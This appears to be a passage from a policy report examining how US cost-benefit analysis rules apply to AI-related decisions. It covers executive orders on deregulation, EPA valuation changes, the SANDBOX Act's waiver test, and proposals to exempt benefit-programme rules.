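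Some rulings don't require a cost-benefit analysis because of who makes them or what form they take. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission decided that a 1991 law on automated phone calls covers AI-generated voices, so callers need consent to use them. The commission was an independent agency whose rules OIRA did not then review, and it presented the decision as an interpretation of existing law. Guidance documents usually don't require an analysis either. Kraus notes that the Labor Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took AI-related guidance off their websites within a month of President Trump's return to office. Neither agency had to estimate the effect on workers or job applicants.

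Pilots can be large, as when the agency that runs Medicare began a six-year trial in six states in January 2026. Private companies in the trial use AI to help decide in advance whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. A clinician must confirm each refusal, and the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. The agency set up the trial through a notice rather than a rule. A full analysis would have compared the useless treatment avoided with the useful treatment wrongly refused or delayed, the same comparison the benefits office has to make.

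Fully analyzing every memo and purchase would waste a lot of staff time, and a pilot can produce evidence that no forecast could. Still, the amount of analysis should depend on the size of the effects, and at present it depends more on the legal form of the decision. Software that decides a million claims may not need the full analysis required for a rule that costs businesses $100 million a year.

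### Ten repeals for one new rule

When an agency does write a rule, it also faces the ten-for-one test and a cap on net regulatory costs under Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025). For fiscal year 2025, the total cost of new regulations, minus savings from repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". For later years, OMB's director sets an allowance for each agency, which may permit some increase. Laws that require a rule take priority over the cap, and nobody can enforce the order in court.

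This test does not count benefits. In a hypothetical case, an agency proposes a rule on hiring software that would cost employers $100 million a year and bring applicants $250 million in benefits. It finds ten old rules that would save $100 million a year if repealed.

| Per year | Old rules are mostly obsolete | Old rules still work well |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the new rule | +$250 million | +$250 million |
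| Cost of the new rule | −$100 million | −$100 million |
| Cost saved by the repeals | +$100 million | +$100 million |
| Benefits lost through the repeals | −$20 million | −$400 million |
| Net benefit | +$230 million | −$150 million |
| Change in regulatory cost | 0 | 0 |

The cap treats the two cases alike. A cost-benefit analysis would distinguish them only if it put a dollar value on the benefits of the old rules. If those benefits were privacy or an explanation for a refusal, and the analysis described them only in words, it would show a gain of $250 million in both cases. Putting a dollar value on the new rule's benefits would not help the rule under the cap, because the agency would need the same savings however large those benefits were.

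The order's supporters have a reasonable argument for a budget. Compliance costs do not appear in the government's accounts, so officials can add to them without feeling any limit, and agencies rarely go back to check whether old rules still work. The order compares the cap to managing public spending. An agency with a fixed allowance also has some reason to choose the rules that do the most good per dollar, which requires estimating benefits. But the order does not require agencies to consider what they give up by cancelling rules, as a household would when cutting its spending.

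The order's broad definition of a regulation includes guidance documents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), so an agency could count withdrawn advice on AI and discrimination towards the ten it must repeal. Rules on immigration, homeland security and national security are exempt from the cap. An agency could therefore write a rule on scanning travellers' faces without repealing anything, but it would have to find ten items to repeal if it wrote a rule protecting job applicants from hiring software.

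EPA has claimed very large savings from repealing major environmental rules. *Phantom Deregulatory Savings* (Farber, 2026) calls the claim "a house of cards, based more on spin than economics".

### Health benefits without a price

In January 2026 EPA also stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone when it analysed its new limits on pollution from new gas turbines. Companies building AI data centres have been buying such turbines to generate electricity. For decades these health benefits had been among the largest monetised benefits of federal regulation.

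EPA said its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision. It said it would keep estimating emissions and would return to dollar values when it had enough confidence in the models. It also denied that leaving out dollar values meant ignoring people's health. Critics, including Richard Revesz, who ran OIRA under President Biden, objected that protecting public health is EPA's purpose. Many researchers consider the link between fine particles and early death one of the best documented in environmental health.

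The benefit estimates in the power plant case were uncertain, ranging from $37 billion to $90 billion, and almost all of the benefit came from pollutants other than the toxic ones EPA was regulating. But an analyst can report a wide range or test a lower figure. If the true benefit had been only a tenth of EPA's lowest estimate, it would have been $3.7 billion. That is too little to cover the $9.6 billion cost, but more than 600 times the $6 million that remains if those pollutants are given no dollar value. Leaving the number out is a much larger error than most of those EPA was worried about.

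HHS's sepsis estimate rested on an assumption about what hospitals buy. The dollar value EPA put on fine-particle pollution rested on decades of research, yet EPA could still remove it. An agency has to give reasons that would satisfy a court, so good evidence makes removal harder, but the executive orders leave the choice largely to the administration in office.

### The SANDBOX Act's test

Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would apply a different comparison of benefits and risks to AI. A company could ask for a temporary waiver of federal rules to test or sell an AI product, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. The agency responsible for each rule would decide whether the benefits outweighed the risks. The full text, in AGORA's *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), lists the benefits and risks to be compared.

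| Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|
| Gains to consumers | Injury, death or a substantial effect on health |
| More efficient operations for the applicant | Physical harm to a consumer's property or assets |
| Wider economic opportunities | Unfair or deceptive trade practices |
| New jobs | |
| Progress in AI | |

The analysis counts jobs only when the product creates them. If the insurer in the earlier example needed a waiver for its claims software, its saving of $2.5 million a year would count as efficiency, but the 100 clerks' loss of $8.6 million would not match any entry in the right-hand column.

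Privacy violations and discrimination could count as unfair trade practices, though an agency would have to stretch that phrase to cover some cases. A wrongful refusal of credit does no physical harm to property. The bill also defines a health risk as one "likely to cause" harm, which could exclude an unlikely catastrophe however many people it might kill.

The procedure also favours approval. An agency has 90 days to answer, with one possible 30-day extension, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) would treat silence as no objection. An agency that refuses must explain how likely the harm is and why it could not approve part of the request. The company may then appeal to OSTP, which makes the final decision. OSTP's director may also propose waivers, and would rule on the appeal if an agency turned one down. Waivers last two years, and OSTP could renew them up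 to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

Under the bill, consumers could still sue for actual damages, and a company would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours and tell the public that its product was being tested. Kraus points out that OSTP could not waive federal statutes or state laws. Companies would also report on benefits, risks and harm during each waiver. These reports could supply some of the evidence missing from the California and HHS analyses, although the companies would be reporting on their own products. OSTP would draw on the waivers to recommend which rules to repeal or amend permanently, and Congress could adopt its recommendations by simple majorities.

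Cruz argues that a sandbox would give entrepreneurs "room to breathe", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Unveils SANDBOX Act to Ease Federal AI Rules*. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that wants fewer barriers to adopting AI, supports his AI policy framework in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*. Kraus thinks the best case for waivers involves rules written for older technology, such as transport regulations that assume a human driver. If such a rule delays a safer vehicle, people are hurt in avoidable crashes that a standard analysis of the old rule would never have counted.

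Kraus gives another example of what the other side fears losing, the requirement that lenders explain why they refused credit. The Chamber of Commerce has recommended relaxing it because some AI models are hard to interpret. The bill could not remove the basic duty, which is set by statute, but OSTP could waive the regulations that spell out what a lender must say. A waiver would make lenders more efficient, which the bill lists as a benefit, but applicants would lose an explanation, which has no price.

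Opponents object most to the bill's breadth and to who would grant the exemptions. Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, warns that a White House office could hand them out to individual businesses as political favours. WGA, the screenwriters' union, argues in a letter that the waivers could reach labour, consumer and environmental protections and would last far longer than any trial needs. Public Citizen, a consumer group, says the bill treats Americans as test subjects. Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* calls it an unprecedented mechanism for broad deregulation. The ten-year limit is hard to defend as an experiment, because a two-year waiver with a comparison group would give better evidence of whether a rule was needed than ten years of companies' reports.

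The bill has not moved since the day Cruz introduced it, when it was referred to his own committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 2750*. The idea reappeared in the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill that would create "AI Innovation Labs" for financial firms. PYMNTS's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox Proposal in CLARITY Act* (2026) reports that a coalition of 78 organisations asked the Senate to remove the labs. In a separate letter, nine civil rights, housing and consumer groups cited tests in which leading chatbots steered Black homebuyers towards areas with fewer economic opportunities (Common Cause et al., 2026). The Senate failed to take up the bill on 15 September 2026, amid opposition from Democrats and a few Republicans, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*. EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis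 Cites Custody Rules* reports that the vote was 49 to 50 and that the bill was still pending in October.

### Dropping the analysis for benefit programmes

Some critics would rather drop the standard method where it works worst. Leiserson, whose tax example appeared earlier, published his plan to exempt transfer rules on 14 October 2026. He would restore the exemption that tax rules had for most of the past 40 years and that President Trump ended in each of his terms. He would add exemptions for Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, the Affordable Care Act's insurance marketplaces and food aid, and let agencies propose others one rule at a time. OIRA would no longer approve these rules, and a president could make all these changes without Congress.

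Leiserson argues that cancelling out transfers biases the analysis against rules that raise revenue or help poorer people. The analysis also gives opponents a misleading number to use in public and in court, and takes up months of officials' time. *Justifying Redistributive Regulations* (Lienke 2023) adds that the usual excuse for ignoring distribution, that Congress can fix it through taxes and benefits, makes no sense when the rule itself fills in the details of a benefit programme.

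The proposal would matter for AI when an agency's rule required the software. Suppose the government required every state to check food aid claims with the invented office's software. At present, the headline figure would be a gain of $54 million a year. Under Leiserson's proposal, the agency could drop that total and report the households' loss and the treasury's gain separately. A rule requiring the second tool, which finds people who have not claimed, would no longer start with a reported loss of $50 million. Neither change would affect an office that bought the software on its own, because it needs no analysis now.

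The main objection to the proposal is that the agency could also report only the $60 million it saves on administration. A required analysis, however flawed, makes officials write down who would be worse off, and people outside the agency check it. If the agency drops the misleading total, it could also leave out the hours households spend on appeals and the evictions that follow a wrongful refusal. *Applying the Regulatory Report Card to Tax Regulations* gives some reason for concern. It says that the Treasury's analyses from before regular White House review began in 2018 would "undoubtedly fail" a strict quality test, and that those from the first years of review would probably have failed too, so review did not quickly bring them up to standard.

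Leiserson answers that agencies would still publish an analysis suited to the decision and courts would still demand reasons. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes an article by Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant, who write that such analysis should help policymakers judge whether compliance costs are worth bearing and help rules survive legal challenge. That is a sensible aim, but judges mostly see evidence that the agency or commenters put on record, and benefit claimants rarely have economists to write their comments.

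*Putting the Public Benefit in Cost Benefit Analysis of Tax Regulations* describes a proposal by Hemel, Nou and Weisbach to repair the method by counting revenue as a benefit when it comes from people changing their behaviour. Other revenue would still cancel out as a transfer. Suppose someone pays a lawyer $99 to avoid $100 in tax, and a new rule closes the loophole. She is $1 worse off, the treasury gains $100, and the lawyer's time is free for something useful. Counting the $100 as a benefit is nearly right, since the net gain is $99. The proposal suits wrongful refusals much less well, because a household that loses $2,000 in benefits through a software error has not changed its behaviour, so the loss would still cancel out.

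Leiserson's exemptions also apply to whole programmes, whose rules can do more than move money. A Medicare rule on how hospitals use AI would affect patients' health, which the standard method can value in money, yet an exemption for everything related to Medicare would seem to cover the rule. A narrower exemption would drop the net-benefit total for the money transferred but still require estimates of time, health effects and wrongful refusals.
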